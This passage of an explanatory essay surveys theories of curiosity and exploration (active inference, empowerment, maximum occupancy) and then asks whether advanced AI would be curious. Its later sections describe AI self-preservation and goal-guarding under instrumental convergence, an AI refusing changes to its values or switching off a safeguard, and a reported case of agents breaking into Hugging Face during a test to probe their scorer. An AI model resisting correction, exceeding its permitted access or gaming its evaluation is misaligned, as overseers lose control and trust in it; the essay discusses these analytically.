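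When nothing useful is left to learn, the agent keeps exploring for as long as anything might still change its beliefs, and then stops. Static on a television screen doesn't hold its attention if its model treats the static as noise. The simulations don't properly test whether the agent keeps exploring after useful information runs out, because the agent that stopped visiting the cue had run out of useful information and all other information at the same time. An agent that sought only useful information would have stopped there too.

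The agent should behave as a curious one would on all three tests, in each case because of the epistemic term. An agent that had the same preferences for food and water but minimized the free energy of the future instead of expected free energy would have no reason to leave the Homeostatic Room and would always take the meal over the card.

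## Agents for which exploring comes first

An active inference agent seeks information as well as food. A more radical proposal leaves food out of the objective. The agent aims only to keep many possible futures open, and it eats because dying would leave it with none. *Intrinsic Motivation as Constrained Entropy Maximization* describes this as reversing the traditional view that curiosity evolved because it helps agents get rewards.

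### Empowerment

Most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no wine in the house. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, use this example to explain a measure that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Roughly, an agent's empowerment is how much control it has over what it will sense next. Belikov (2026), in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, gives a formula equivalent to

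empowerment(s) = max over p(a|s) of [H(S′|s) − H(S′|A, s)]

where s is the agent's present state, A its action and S′ the state that follows. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that equals ln n for n equally likely possibilities and 0 for a certainty. The first term is high when the agent could reach many different states, and the second is high when it can't predict what its actions will do. The maximum is over all the ways it could choose its actions.

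An agent that can step in four directions has an empowerment of ln 4, or about 1.39, in the middle of an open floor. In a corner, two of the steps hit a wall and leave the agent where it is, so there are three possible results and its empowerment is ln 3, or about 1.10. If the floor moves the agent at random regardless of what it does, the two terms cancel and its empowerment is 0. A dead agent's empowerment is also 0, so an agent that seeks empowerment avoids death without a separate motive to survive.

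An agent that looks only one step ahead can miss control that takes several actions. Belikov describes a device that responds only after two actions, and its response depends on whether they differed. An agent that judges each action separately finds that it controls nothing, although the two together determine the response. Researchers therefore often compute empowerment over several steps.

Empowerment's inventors presented it as an aid to survival. They argued that natural selection gives too little feedback to prepare an animal for every situation, so selection might instead equip animals with a general preference for having options. Salge and colleagues treat empowerment as a stand-in for an animal's prospects of surviving and reproducing. They also say that it isn't designed to make an agent explore, which fits Gruaz and colleagues' poor results with it.

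### The maximum occupancy principle

An agent could also aim to use its options. Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that animals try to follow as wide a variety of paths as possible, where a path is a sequence of actions and the states they lead to. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. The value of being in state s is

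V(s) = E[Σ γᵗ (α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ))]

where the sum runs over all future steps t, γ is the discount factor and E is the average over what may happen. The first entropy measures how varied the agent's own actions are. The second measures how unpredictable their results are. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and in most of the simulations β is 0, so only the variety of actions matters. An action that the agent always takes in some situation then earns nothing, while one that it takes a quarter of the time earns ln 4.

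Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets these conditions: an unlikely step counts for more than a likely one, the measure is smooth, and the value of a two-step path is the sum of the values of its steps. The proof is a good reason to use entropy to measure how widely an agent ranges, but it gives no reason to think that animals aim to range widely.

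### Why such an agent eats

Suppose a step is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, to an agent when it can choose freely among four actions, and 0 when it has no choice. Death is also worth 0. The agent has enough energy for 5 steps. Food 3 steps away would add energy for 10 more, but the agent has to walk straight to it, so it has no choice on those 3 steps.

If the agent ignores the food, it gets 5 free steps, worth 6.9 in total. If it fetches the food, it spends 3 units of energy on the walk and then has 12 free steps, worth 16.6. Its decision depends on how much it discounts the future:

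| Discount factor | Ignore the food | Fetch the food |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discounting) | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| 0.9 | 5.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 0.35 |

A patient agent therefore eats, even though its objective doesn't include food, while a short-sighted one plays until it starves. The patient agent may also put off eating. If it can take its first 2 free steps before walking to the food, without getting further from it, its total at a discount factor of 0.9 rises from 7.3 to about 8.0.

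The same objective makes the agent occasionally choose a fatal step, because that step also counts as an option. When β is 0 and results are certain, the best policy takes each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power γV(s′)/α, where s′ is the state it leads to. For a fatal action this power is 0, so the probability is small but never zero. On a cliff path where three of the four possible steps are always safe and the fourth is always fatal, an agent with a discount factor of 0.9 and α set to 1 steps off about once in 59,000 steps. With a discount factor of 0.5, it steps off 9 per cent of the time.

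### Foraging, dodging and dancing

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues first tested the principle in a grid of four rooms, each with food in one corner. Moving or standing still used a unit of energy, and an agent without energy died. The agent that maximised the variety of its actions visited all four rooms. When its energy ran low, it went almost directly to food, ate, and wandered again. An agent that maximised its reward from food spent most of its time beside one food source, even though the researchers made it act at random often enough to match the first agent's lifespan. An agent that moved entirely at random died before it had seen much. An agent seeking empowerment went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food.

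In a second world, a simulated mouse had to reach food while a cat chased it. The mouse often lured the cat round an obstacle and then ran to the food. It went clockwise about as often as anticlockwise, while a mouse rewarded for each step it stayed alive went clockwise up to 90 per cent of the time. The first mouse usually kept away from the cat, but it risked being caught when it was close to starving.

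The researchers also simulated a cart with a pole hinged to it, which "died" if the pole tilted more than 36 degrees or the cart hit the edge. A cart that sought variety swung its pole from side to side. A cart rewarded for staying alive kept the pole nearly upright, as far from danger as possible.

The most lifelike example is a simulated four-legged body called the Ant. The version that sought variety learned to walk, jump and spin without any reward for these movements. When the researchers gave it an energy supply and placed it far from food, it walked straight to the food and then made random trips away from it. Moreno-Bote and colleagues contrast it with an Ant rewarded for its speed to the right, which only runs that way.

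That contrast shows little about reward in general, because the second Ant's designers rewarded it for running to the right. In the 2024 experiment, the designers rewarded the rival Ant for staying alive, and it hardly went anywhere. Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue more generally that for any fixed reward, some best policy involves no randomness, so behaviour becomes repetitive as learning proceeds. But a policy without randomness can still cover a lot of ground. Singh and colleagues rewarded their agent for doing something it hadn't done recently, and it kept touring the corridors systematically.

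The comparison with survival is also somewhat unfair. In the grid worlds, the researchers gave both agents a complete and correct model of their surroundings, so neither had anything to learn. An agent rewarded for staying alive has no reason to explore there. If the same agent relied on an unreliable spring and there was an untested well nearby, it would go and look at the well.

Unlike the other cases, though, these simulations show that eating can follow from a motive to keep moving, without any reward for food or any set point for energy. The designers only had to specify that the agent dies when its energy runs out.

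### The regress of goals

The simulations show that bodily needs can serve exploration, and Moreno-Bote and colleagues also argue that a motive like exploration should govern an agent's other goals. If each goal is active only because a higher one activates it, the explanation never ends unless there is a single permanent objective at the top. They call this regress the "homungoalus" problem, after the homunculus, an imaginary little man in the head whose behaviour would need another little man to explain it.

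Survival, which Moreno-Bote and colleagues list as another possible objective, would stop the regress equally well. It is a permanent goal that no drink satisfies for good, and it explains why thirst comes and goes. They even suggest that it might be closely related to generating movement. Keramati and Gutkin's combined drive would also stop the regress, since the animal next does whatever reduces that drive most usefully.

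Stopping the regress may not even require an objective. Hunger and thirst could compete directly, with the stronger one controlling the animal and nothing deciding between them. The argument therefore shows that something must settle conflicts between goals, but not whether that is exploring, surviving or a simple contest.

To tell whether an agent values survival or keeping futures open, we need cases where the two motives lead to different actions. In the example of the food 3 steps away, the agent with a discount factor of 0.5 starves because it places no value on steps it is forced to take. An agent that got 1 point for each step alive would fetch the food at any discount factor, because the steps toward the food would earn points too. The difference is starker for an agent that can only ever take one action, with only one possible result. Under the maximum occupancy principle, its value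 is 0, the same as if it were dead, so it would have no reason to prefer lifelong paralysis to death, whereas an agent that valued survival would have one.

Real animals may not fit either description exactly. Keeping options open could also be an animal's top motive, even if that motive exists only because it helped the animal's ancestors survive. Salge and colleagues think of empowerment this way.

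### Is varied movement curiosity?

The simulated agents that seek variety move around without trying to find anything out, like someone who varies his route as he paces a familiar platform, waiting for a train. With β at 0, their formula contains no term for what they know or might learn, and in the grid worlds they knew everything from the start.

There is good evidence that animals are restless in this way. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out that mice still make occasional random choices in simple tasks after long training, and that adult male songbirds sing a mastered song with more variation when alone than when courting. If variety only served learning, it would be hard to explain why it persists once there is nothing left to learn. However, some of this variety may be error, or a precaution in case the task changes.

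Restlessness also fits Harlow's monkeys, which kept taking apart a familiar puzzle, but not the rats whose interest in a new object faded as they got used to it. An agent that values only varied action would value its hundredth visit to a room as much as its first, if it could move about just as freely.

Some animals seem to like variety for its own sake. *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents* (Kutscher, Keller and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which mice preferred highly variable stimuli and kept preferring them, sometimes more strongly, after the stimuli had become familiar. A motive to learn would have faded by then. But this preference concerns what the mice sensed, so it supports a positive β more than a taste for varied movement.

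Moreno-Bote and colleagues offer a way to include knowledge, by letting a "state" be a state of belief as well as a position in space. An agent that puts a large weight on unpredictable changes in its beliefs will look for observations that teach it something. Such an agent would be curious because its designer chose to count beliefs as states and give them that weight, which is much like adding a curiosity bonus.

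### Noise, roulette and toys

A positive β makes an agent value unpredictable results, including those that teach it nothing. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested this by making one of the four rooms noisy, so that any action in it moved the agent to a random neighbouring square. Agents with a larger β spent more time in that room, while patient agents spent less, because they couldn't control their movement there and so couldn't be sure of getting back to food.

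In another simulation, an agent could open a fence that kept its randomly wandering pet in one part of the grid. The agent left the fence open about half the time when β was 0 and almost always when β was 1. The researchers call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent opened the fence because a loose pet is less predictable, and it should do the same for anything else that moves at random.

Even with β at 0, an agent can get stuck in front of something that offers many choices. Moreno-Bote and colleagues imagine a gambler who never leaves an enormous roulette wheel because each spin allows a huge number of bets. On an ordinary wheel, choosing among 37 numbers to bet on is worth ln 37, or 3.6, which is 2.6 times as much as choosing among four directions to step in.

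A deeper difficulty is that the number of actions depends partly on how the designer divides them up. If a designer replaces the four directions with 400 slightly different angles, each step is worth 6.0 instead of 1.39, although the agent may have gained little that matters to it. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues consider a measure that corrects for the number of available actions. Without any other reward, an agent using this measure moves at random and doesn't avoid death.

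An agent that seeks empowerment won't be captivated by noise, but it can be by a toy. Belikov suggests that such an agent might become obsessed with a switch that has many settings, because the switch responds immediately and predictably. He compares this to people who can't stop playing computer games. In another of his examples, an agent with a notebook learns to write random symbols in it because it can later read back exactly what it did. An agent that seeks information can fail in the same way. If it treats each throw of a fair die as a fact to be learned, it gains ln 6, or about 1.8, nats of information from every throw, no matter how many times it throws the die.

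Belikov doubts that any change to the agent would solve this, and proposes changing its world instead. Each action would use energy, and an agent short of energy would move clumsily. Since clumsiness reduces control, an agent that sought empowerment would have to leave its toy and look for food. He has proposed experiments with toys, noise and prey, but hasn't yet run them.

Hunger would interrupt the agent at the switch, but it could go back to the switch after eating. Belikov recognises that an agent with a fixed objective may find a few rewarding activities and repeat them for ever. In his view, open-ended behaviour also needs a world that keeps producing new challenges, for example through competitors that learn. The behaviour of the man on the platform doesn't meet that standard, even if he never stops walking, though it is open-ended in the weaker sense that it doesn't end when his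 needs are met.

### Twenty motives and nine flies

Kutscher and colleagues used fruit flies to compare many of these theories. They gave simulated flies a realistic body and seven basic behaviours, such as walking forward, turning hard left and grooming. They trained agents with 20 intrinsic rewards and no other reward. The intrinsic rewards included several kinds of curiosity, a few measures of how varied the agent's experience was, and four versions of empowerment.

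The comparison came from an earlier experiment in which researchers recorded the brains of nine real flies as they walked on a floating ball in the dark, with their heads held still. Activity in one small region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds later. Kutscher and colleagues put their trained agents on a simulated ball, also without sight or smell, and tested whether their networks' activity predicted turns equally early.

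Nine of the 20 agents never turned, or turned only one way. The best match came from a method called DIAYN, short for "Diversity is all you need". It gives the agent an arbitrary label at the start of a run and rewards it for behaving in a way that allows a second network to guess the label from what the agent senses. It also rewards varied actions. Only this agent and one with a curiosity reward called Never Give Up were about as predictable as the flies, or more so. These are the percentages of turns predicted correctly, where guessing would give 50:

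| Prediction from | Flies | DIAYN | Never Give Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain or network activity | 66.5 | 82.1 | 65.4 |
| Movement alone | 60.5 | 74.7 | 66.3 |

Never Give Up is closer to the flies on both figures, but Kutscher and colleagues prefer DIAYN because its internal activity predicted turns better than its movements did, by the same ratio as in the flies. DIAYN's nine runs, each with a different label, also differed from one another about as much as the nine flies did, some turning mostly left and others mostly right.

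None of the versions of empowerment matched the flies. The methods named in the study don't include the maximum occupancy principle, although DIAYN's reward for varied actions has the same form. But the principle fits poorly with individual flies' tendency to favour one direction, which made the flies more varied as a group than as individuals. The simulated mouse that sought variety went both ways about equally often.

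The study can't show whether exploring comes before bodily needs, because none of the 20 rewards involved those needs. A fly on a ball in the dark also has almost nothing to discover, so the experiment compares explanations of spontaneous turning more than explanations of curiosity. Kutscher and colleagues suggest that a small brain may manage only one style of exploring, and that evolution therefore spreads different styles across the population, which helps the species cover more ground. If they are right, here too selection favoured the best-fitting motive because it helped flies survive.

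### A well-fed agent that knows its world

Agents that seek variety most clearly pass the test of continuing to explore when their needs are met, because that is when they vary their behaviour most. The Ant, for example, wandered after it had fed. An agent that seeks empowerment does worse on this test, because once fed it returns to where it has the most control and stays nearby.

Unlike a curious agent, one that seeks empowerment would give up nothing for information that doesn't increase its control, and one that values only varied actions would give up nothing for useless information either. A positive β can change this. The thirsty monkeys, for example, chose between a symbol that showed the size of their drink and one that didn't. If a state is whatever the monkey can observe, the total surprise is the same either way, but it comes earlier with the informative symbol. An agent with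 a positive β that discounts the future would therefore prefer that symbol, and would give up a little water for it.

Suppose the uninformative option showed one of two meaningless symbols at random. An agent that seeks surprise would then be surprised twice, once by the symbol and once by the drink, so it should prefer that option to the informative one and be willing to give up more for it. A monkey that wanted to know what was coming would prefer the informative option. Experimenters could therefore use this choice to distinguish a taste for surprise from a desire for information.

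The agent that seeks variety carries on exactly as before when it has nothing useful left to learn, or even nothing at all. A curious animal would by then have lost interest in the four rooms and would leave if it could, but this agent would leave only if it expected more freedom of action outside.

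## Whether an advanced AI would be curious

An AI far more capable than people would need no food, water or air, and its designers might never give it a motive to survive. It would probably try to stay in existence anyway, because it could achieve very little once switched off. Similar reasoning suggests it would try to learn about the world. The dispute is over whether it would be curious or would only look for information it expected to use.

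### Instrumental convergence

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that AIs with very different goals would behave alike in some respects, because nearly every goal is easier to reach for an agent that keeps running, has plenty of resources and doesn't let anyone change its goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed this idea and called it instrumental convergence. He listed survival, stable goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources as things that almost any capable agent would want as means to its goals. An AI that wanted to cure malaria and one that wanted to prove theorems would both have a reason to find out why their power supply kept failing.

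*A mind needn't be curious to reap the benefits of curiosity* illustrates the point about survival with computer scientist Stuart Russell's remark that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. A robot sent to fetch coffee doesn't need to fear death to work out that a truck would destroy it and reject any plan that involves walking in front of one.

Thirst is one of an animal's basic motives, but this robot stays alive only so that it can get the coffee. If it also explores the building to find the coffee machine, it does so for the same reason, not because it needs to survive.

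Instrumental convergence gives an AI a reason to learn what helps with its goal, but Bostrom acknowledged that not all knowledge would help with every goal. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria has to study mosquitoes, but it may never have a reason to find out who composed a tune it has heard.

### Exploring without curiosity

The fullest argument that an advanced AI would explore without being curious is in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares and Yudkowsky are answering people who hope that a superintelligence would inevitably share human feelings, including a love of novelty, and would therefore treat humanity well.

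Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any effective mind has to investigate, since an AI that never looked into anything unfamiliar might die because of something it didn't know. But a mind could estimate the value of information and investigate whatever seems worth the effort. They think people overlook this possibility and consider only a mind that delights in discovery and a mind that never tries to find anything out.

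The obvious difficulty is information whose use nobody can foresee. A person may dig at an odd patch of ground just to see what is there, and find treasure. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that a mind can learn from experience how often such digging turns up something valuable. Suppose an AI has records of 500 such patches, one of which hid something worth 1,000 hours of work. A patch is then worth two hours of work on average, so the AI should dig wherever digging takes less than two hours, even though it has no idea what it will find.

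An observer might well call this AI curious. But if the patches stopped yielding rewards, the AI would lower its estimate and stop digging, whereas a curious agent would keep digging until it lost interest in what patches contain.

A superintelligence's estimates would often be rough. Exact planning is impossible in a large world, so even a superintelligence would need rules of thumb, and curiosity might be one of them. But unlike a rat, it could change a rule if it noticed that the rule was wasting effort.

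Yudkowsky and Soares also think human curiosity is poorly aimed. For a long time people were content to believe that an angry Thor threw lightning bolts. Students who learn how lightning really works are often bored by the mathematics, though it has far more practical value than the myth. Natural selection shaped human curiosity long before anyone studied physics, and hasn't had time to adjust it. An AI that estimated the value of information could turn to a new science as soon as the science proved useful, and it wouldn't waste time on useless puzzles.

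"Can curiosity be explained by basic maintenance motives?" concludes that a superintelligence would most likely, though not certainly, investigate things through this kind of calculation. It claims with more confidence that an AI wouldn't specifically care about human-like curiosity.

### Whether an AI would choose to be curious

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI without curiosity wouldn't necessarily decide to acquire it after seeing how much people enjoy it. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with tiny titanium cubes. Someone offers to alter it so that it pursues happiness. The AI correctly predicts that it would be happy afterwards and wouldn't want to change back. It also predicts that it would spend some resources on being happy and would make fewer cubes. It refuses because it judges the offer by the number of cubes.

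They apply the same reasoning to curiosity, arguing that an AI that already investigates whatever is worth investigating would gain nothing from enjoying it. They compare offering the AI this enjoyment to offering a person a drug that makes them love opening car doors. The drug wouldn't improve anyone's shopping trips, and someone who got addicted might stand in the car park opening and closing the door.

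This argument is convincing about an AI that starts without curiosity, but the same reasoning implies that an AI that valued finding things out would refuse to give up its curiosity, because it would predict that it would discover less without it. Keeping one's goals is on both Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists. Yet Yudkowsky and Soares say that even an AI with a basic curiosity drive might well replace it with a more efficient calculation.

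They can defend this by distinguishing between having a drive and approving of it. A student who keeps reaching for her phone may install an app that blocks it, because she feels the pull without valuing it. An AI might treat its own pull towards novelty in the same way. So the outcome depends on whether the AI only has the drive or also values what the drive makes it do. That depends on its training, and the story about titanium cubes doesn't help to predict which of these will happen.

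### The cheesecake example

Yudkowsky had made a related argument about boredom in *In Praise of Boredom* (2009). People get bored with playing the same level of a video game, even if the pixels change shade, but they don't want to get bored with breathing or thinking. He allowed that every rational agent has to divide its effort between trying new things and using what it already knows, but denied that this would give it anything like human boredom. An AI that wanted only paperclips would begin by looking hard for better ways to make them. It would look less as the remaining improvements got smaller, and eventually it would just repeat the best method it had found.

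The 2025 supplement retells this with cheesecake. A superintelligence that controls a billion galaxies wants to eat tasty cheesecake but can't calculate the best recipe in advance. It spends its first million years using up one galaxy to try every plausible kind, never exactly the same one twice. Once the expected gain from another recipe becomes negligible, it turns all the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it has found. It eats that until the end of time, knowing that a human would be bored but not caring.

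A small calculation shows why the exploring stops. At each meal an agent can eat the best cheesecake it knows, of quality m, or try a new kind whose quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Trying a new kind lowers the quality of that meal by m − ½ on average and raises the quality of every later meal by (1 − m)²/2 on average. With T meals still to come afterwards, the agent should try something new only if

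T(1 − m)²/2 > m − ½

The results for lives of different lengths are roughly as follows.

| Meals to come | Quality at which it stops looking | Kinds tried on average | Share of meals spent exploring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.91 | 11 | 11 per cent |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 33 | 3 per cent |
| 1,000,000 | 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.1 per cent |

An agent with a longer future tries more kinds in total, but trying them takes up a smaller fraction of its life. The superintelligence with a billion galaxies uses only one of them to find the recipe.

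The example depends on the AI's world staying the same. Yudkowsky and Soares specify that a cheesecake's quality doesn't change once the AI knows it, and that the AI doesn't dislike repetition. They also give it control of everything within reach, so it has no rivals to watch. If recipes could get worse, as wells can dry up, the AI would have to keep checking alternatives. If it shared the universe with competitors, it would also have to keep track of what they were doing.

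One objection to the 2009 argument is that boredom is itself instrumentally convergent. Any agent with most of its options still untried benefits from not searching the same place twice. On this view, boredom is just that avoidance of repetition, and the paperclip maker loses it only because it has run out of things worth trying. The objection is right about the agent's behaviour, which Yudkowsky doesn't dispute. He claims that the behaviour ends and that the agent won't miss it. It could last a very long time, though. Anyone who met the cheesecake eater in its first million years would never see it repeat itself, and could easily conclude that it loved novelty.

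### How a means might become an end

*Boredom, Information-Seeking and Exploration* suggests that animals may have come to value information for itself, either through evolution or during an individual's development, because seeking it matters so much to learning and long-term reward. Boredom would then be the corresponding unpleasant feeling, attached to activities that yield no information.

Yudkowsky and Soares concede that training may lead language models to want some instrumental strategies for their own sake, as humans came to. An AI that earned rewards early on for exploring at random might develop its own instincts about information. They think these instincts very probably wouldn't look exactly like human curiosity. In one of their examples, an AI likes code that uses memory elegantly because liking it once served a goal the AI has since outgrown.

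This concession weakens their conclusion more than they suggest. If training can make an AI value tidy code for its own sake, it can presumably do the same with finding things out, which is useful in far more tasks. Their argument shows that a capable AI needn't be curious, but not that training is unlikely to make it so.

Suppose a company trains a coding AI and rewards it only for fixing bugs. One version opens a file when it expects the file to help. Another opens every unfamiliar file because it wants to know what is in it. If opening extra files carries no penalty, both versions fix the same bugs and earn the same reward, so training favours neither. If the company penalises slow work, the second version earns less reward, and further training should gradually remove the habit. Whether this curiosity survives training therefore depends partly on how heavily the designers penalise the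 time it takes.

A commenter on Soares's essay expects powerful AIs to be curious unless designers make a big effort to prevent it. A superintelligence might be able to plan all the right investigations without being curious, but an AI has to reach that level first. Until then, the commenter argues, rewarding it for exploring is very effective because it lets the AI improve its abilities by practising freely on its own.

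Some experiments with smaller agents support this. Ye and colleagues' agents got better at their tasks when training also rewarded them for looking around, and Singh and colleagues' corridor agent found hundreds of times more worms when it was rewarded for doing something different. But language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting text that people had written, and they didn't choose what to read. In a sense they have relied on the writers' curiosity. That may be enough to reach human knowledge but not to go beyond it, so the commenter's argument seems stronger for future systems than for the first language models.

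Even if designers add a curiosity bonus to the training reward, the trained AI may value whatever earned the bonus most reliably instead of what the designers intended. It may also explore only because exploring has been useful.

### Boredom as a safeguard against loops

Another reply to Yudkowsky draws on how language models work. A model chooses each word based on the words before it, so repeating a phrase makes another repetition more likely, and the model can get stuck in a loop. Agents built from such models can get stuck repeating actions in the same way, as Ye and colleagues found when theirs failed at a task. Designers therefore have a reason to add a mechanism that interrupts loops or makes an agent explore more when it has stopped learning. If every successful agent needs such a mechanism, advanced AIs may well have a form of boredom.

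That is a sensible prediction about engineering, but it doesn't answer the cheesecake argument. A safeguard against loops is meant to stop an agent from repeating a mistake, but the cheesecake eater is repeating the best thing it knows how to do, so an interruption would only deprive it of something it values. If it could alter itself, it would switch the safeguard off, unless it had come to value variety for its own sake.

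A mechanical form of boredom also needn't resemble the human one. If an AI counted a pixel of a slightly different shade as something new, it could play what people would call the same game for ever without getting bored.

### Machines that share what they learn

The writer Gwern, the commenter who listed the conditions under which curiosity is worthwhile, published the same text on his website as *AIs May Not Need Sleep or Play*. He argues that curiosity stops being useful and won't emerge if any of those conditions is missing, such as memory or a long enough life to make the effort worthwhile. He thinks AIs may not need curiosity because they can get the same benefits in other ways.

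He begins with play. A kitten needs at least half a year to become a competent hunter, because nobody can copy an adult cat's brain into its head. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and adjust to its new body in seconds or minutes. If that failed, it could learn from the recorded experience of every other robot cat.

Curiosity may be unnecessary for similar reasons. AIs can practise in simulations and learn from what people have already recorded, including enormous amounts of video of people making foolish mistakes. A large number of working robots will also run into many unusual situations by chance, and a single robot doesn't have to last long enough to benefit from what it discovers.

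Gwern suggests that the best way for a large group of robots to explore might look like the opposite of curiosity. Each robot would adopt one theory of the world and act on it without question until the robot succeeded or was destroyed, and the shared model would then learn from the result. In effect, the population would be doing Thompson sampling. The group would explore efficiently even though each robot would resemble a closed-minded fanatic.

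Sharing discoveries changes who has to explore, but it doesn't make exploring less valuable. In the example of the spring and the well, the first visit to the well loses an animal 0.1 drinks on average, and knowing about the well gains it 0.15 drinks a day. If 1,000 robots had the same needs and shared what they found, and the well could supply them all, one scout would lose 0.1 drinks and the group would gain 150 the next day. It would therefore be worthwhile for the group to investigate things that no lone animal should. But the scout could go because a planner had sent it, and the other 999 could stay at the spring.

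His argument is persuasive about what AIs need, but it is weaker evidence about what they will have, since a motive can arise in training without being necessary. Gwern himself holds that AIs will learn any capacity that increases their reward. He points out that GPT-4 did very well although OpenAI had built no bodily drives into it. This shows that designers can leave such drives out, but training may still have produced something similar.

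### Musk's maximally curious AI

When Elon Musk introduced his company xAI in July 2023, he proposed making AI safe by making it curious. He reasoned that an AI trying to understand the universe would be on humanity's side because "humanity is just much more interesting than not", and Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, since someone would have to decide whose morality to use. He also worried that an AI with a clear definition of good could easily switch to pursuing the opposite.

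Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied within days in *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He was fond of the plan because he values curiosity and dislikes the idea of fixing one culture's morality in a machine. But he thought it wouldn't work and would be bad if it did.

Many scientists are curious about fruit flies, he observed, and their curiosity usually harms the flies. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or keep half of humanity happy and use the other half as a control group. Even if it found human happiness interesting for a while, it would eventually know enough and move on, as scientists who have raised colonies of contented rats go back to other experiments. It might also learn with fewer resources by scanning people and simulating them. Soares likewise says in a footnote that keeping humans around is not the most efficient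 way to satisfy a curiosity drive.

Musk's comparison with Mars is also the wrong one, because the AI would be choosing between Earth with people on it and whatever else it could make from the same material.

Musk's view has some merit. Human extinction is irreversible, and a living civilisation keeps producing new things to learn. An AI that expected to have new questions about people in a thousand years would have a reason not to destroy the only source of answers. But this reason protects people only as long as the AI believes it can't get those answers from records and simulations, and it doesn't give the AI a reason to let people live as they choose.

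Alexander's other objection is that nobody knows how to give an AI one particular kind of curiosity. Suppose designers reward an AI for every action that seems curious, and it uncovers Mayan cities in Guatemala and sends probes to the moons of Neptune. It might have learned to want to know where every atom in the solar system is. It could achieve that most completely by emptying the solar system, because there would then be no atoms left to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would make the world more complicated.

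An advanced AI might also measure interest by complexity and come to prefer random noise to people. Alexander suspects that most formal definitions of curiosity have a similar flaw, in that something dull would satisfy them better than anything people find interesting. This is true of simple agents that seek surprise, which will keep watching static.

He recommended first building AIs that follow orders. If Musk ordered such an AI to be maximally curious and it began to dissect people, he could tell it to stop. If Musk had instead made curiosity its basic goal, he would have no control over it afterwards.

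Musk originally described the AI as "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking", and later discussion has centred on truth-seeking. Yudkowsky and Soares say in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, another part of their supplement, that the plan has already misfired. xAI instructed its chatbot Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. Musk has said he tried and failed to fix the chatbot by changing its instructions, and complained that the problem was in the underlying model.

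Yudkowsky and Soares think this happened because nobody knows how to engineer exact desires into an AI. The episode supports Alexander's second objection, since the company got behaviour it hadn't asked for. It has no bearing on his first objection, because Grok had no power over anyone's survival and nobody had shown that it was curious.

### What trained models do

The arguments about superintelligence concern systems that nobody has built, but existing models can show whether training for other goals tends to make an AI want information for its own sake. So far there is little sign that it does. After reinforcement learning on ordinary tasks, Qwen3-4B found about a third less in Ye and colleagues' worlds than it had before, even though the researchers had told it to find out as much as it could. In AdaExploreBench, GPT-6 Luna soon stopped running tests, although there was no penalty for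 running more.

The results from Qwen3-4B are also not conclusive, because it is a small model and, in training, it had no later use for any information it gathered. Larger systems explored much better, but the researchers had told them to explore.

Models sometimes look for information that nobody asked them to find. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face during a test seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked. Knowing this would help an agent get a high score. An agent can therefore go well beyond its task to find information and still be seeking it as a means to another goal.

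A model's statements about its own curiosity are weak evidence either way. Language models learn from people's descriptions of being fascinated by things, so they can produce similar descriptions whether or not they are curious. Soares warns against inferring that an AI has human emotions just because it is good at predicting how people talk about them.

The three tests could be adapted to the coding AI. For this AI, finishing its work corresponds to meeting a need, so researchers could let it continue after it had fixed the bug and see whether it opened any more files. Because it might open them to prepare for the next bug, the researchers could also tell it that this was its last task and deduct part of its reward for each file unrelated to the bug. An AI that only calculated would not open those files. A curious AI might open them despite the penalty, but so might one acting out of habit,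 so the researchers could check whether it lost interest once it understood the code.

The results would be harder to interpret with a more capable AI. It might not believe that this was its last task, or it might see a use for the files that the researchers had missed. It might also have learned during training that people like an AI to seem curious. Experimenters can be fairly sure that early news of a drink is useless to a monkey, but they would have much less reason to trust their judgement of what was useless to an AI that understood more than they did.
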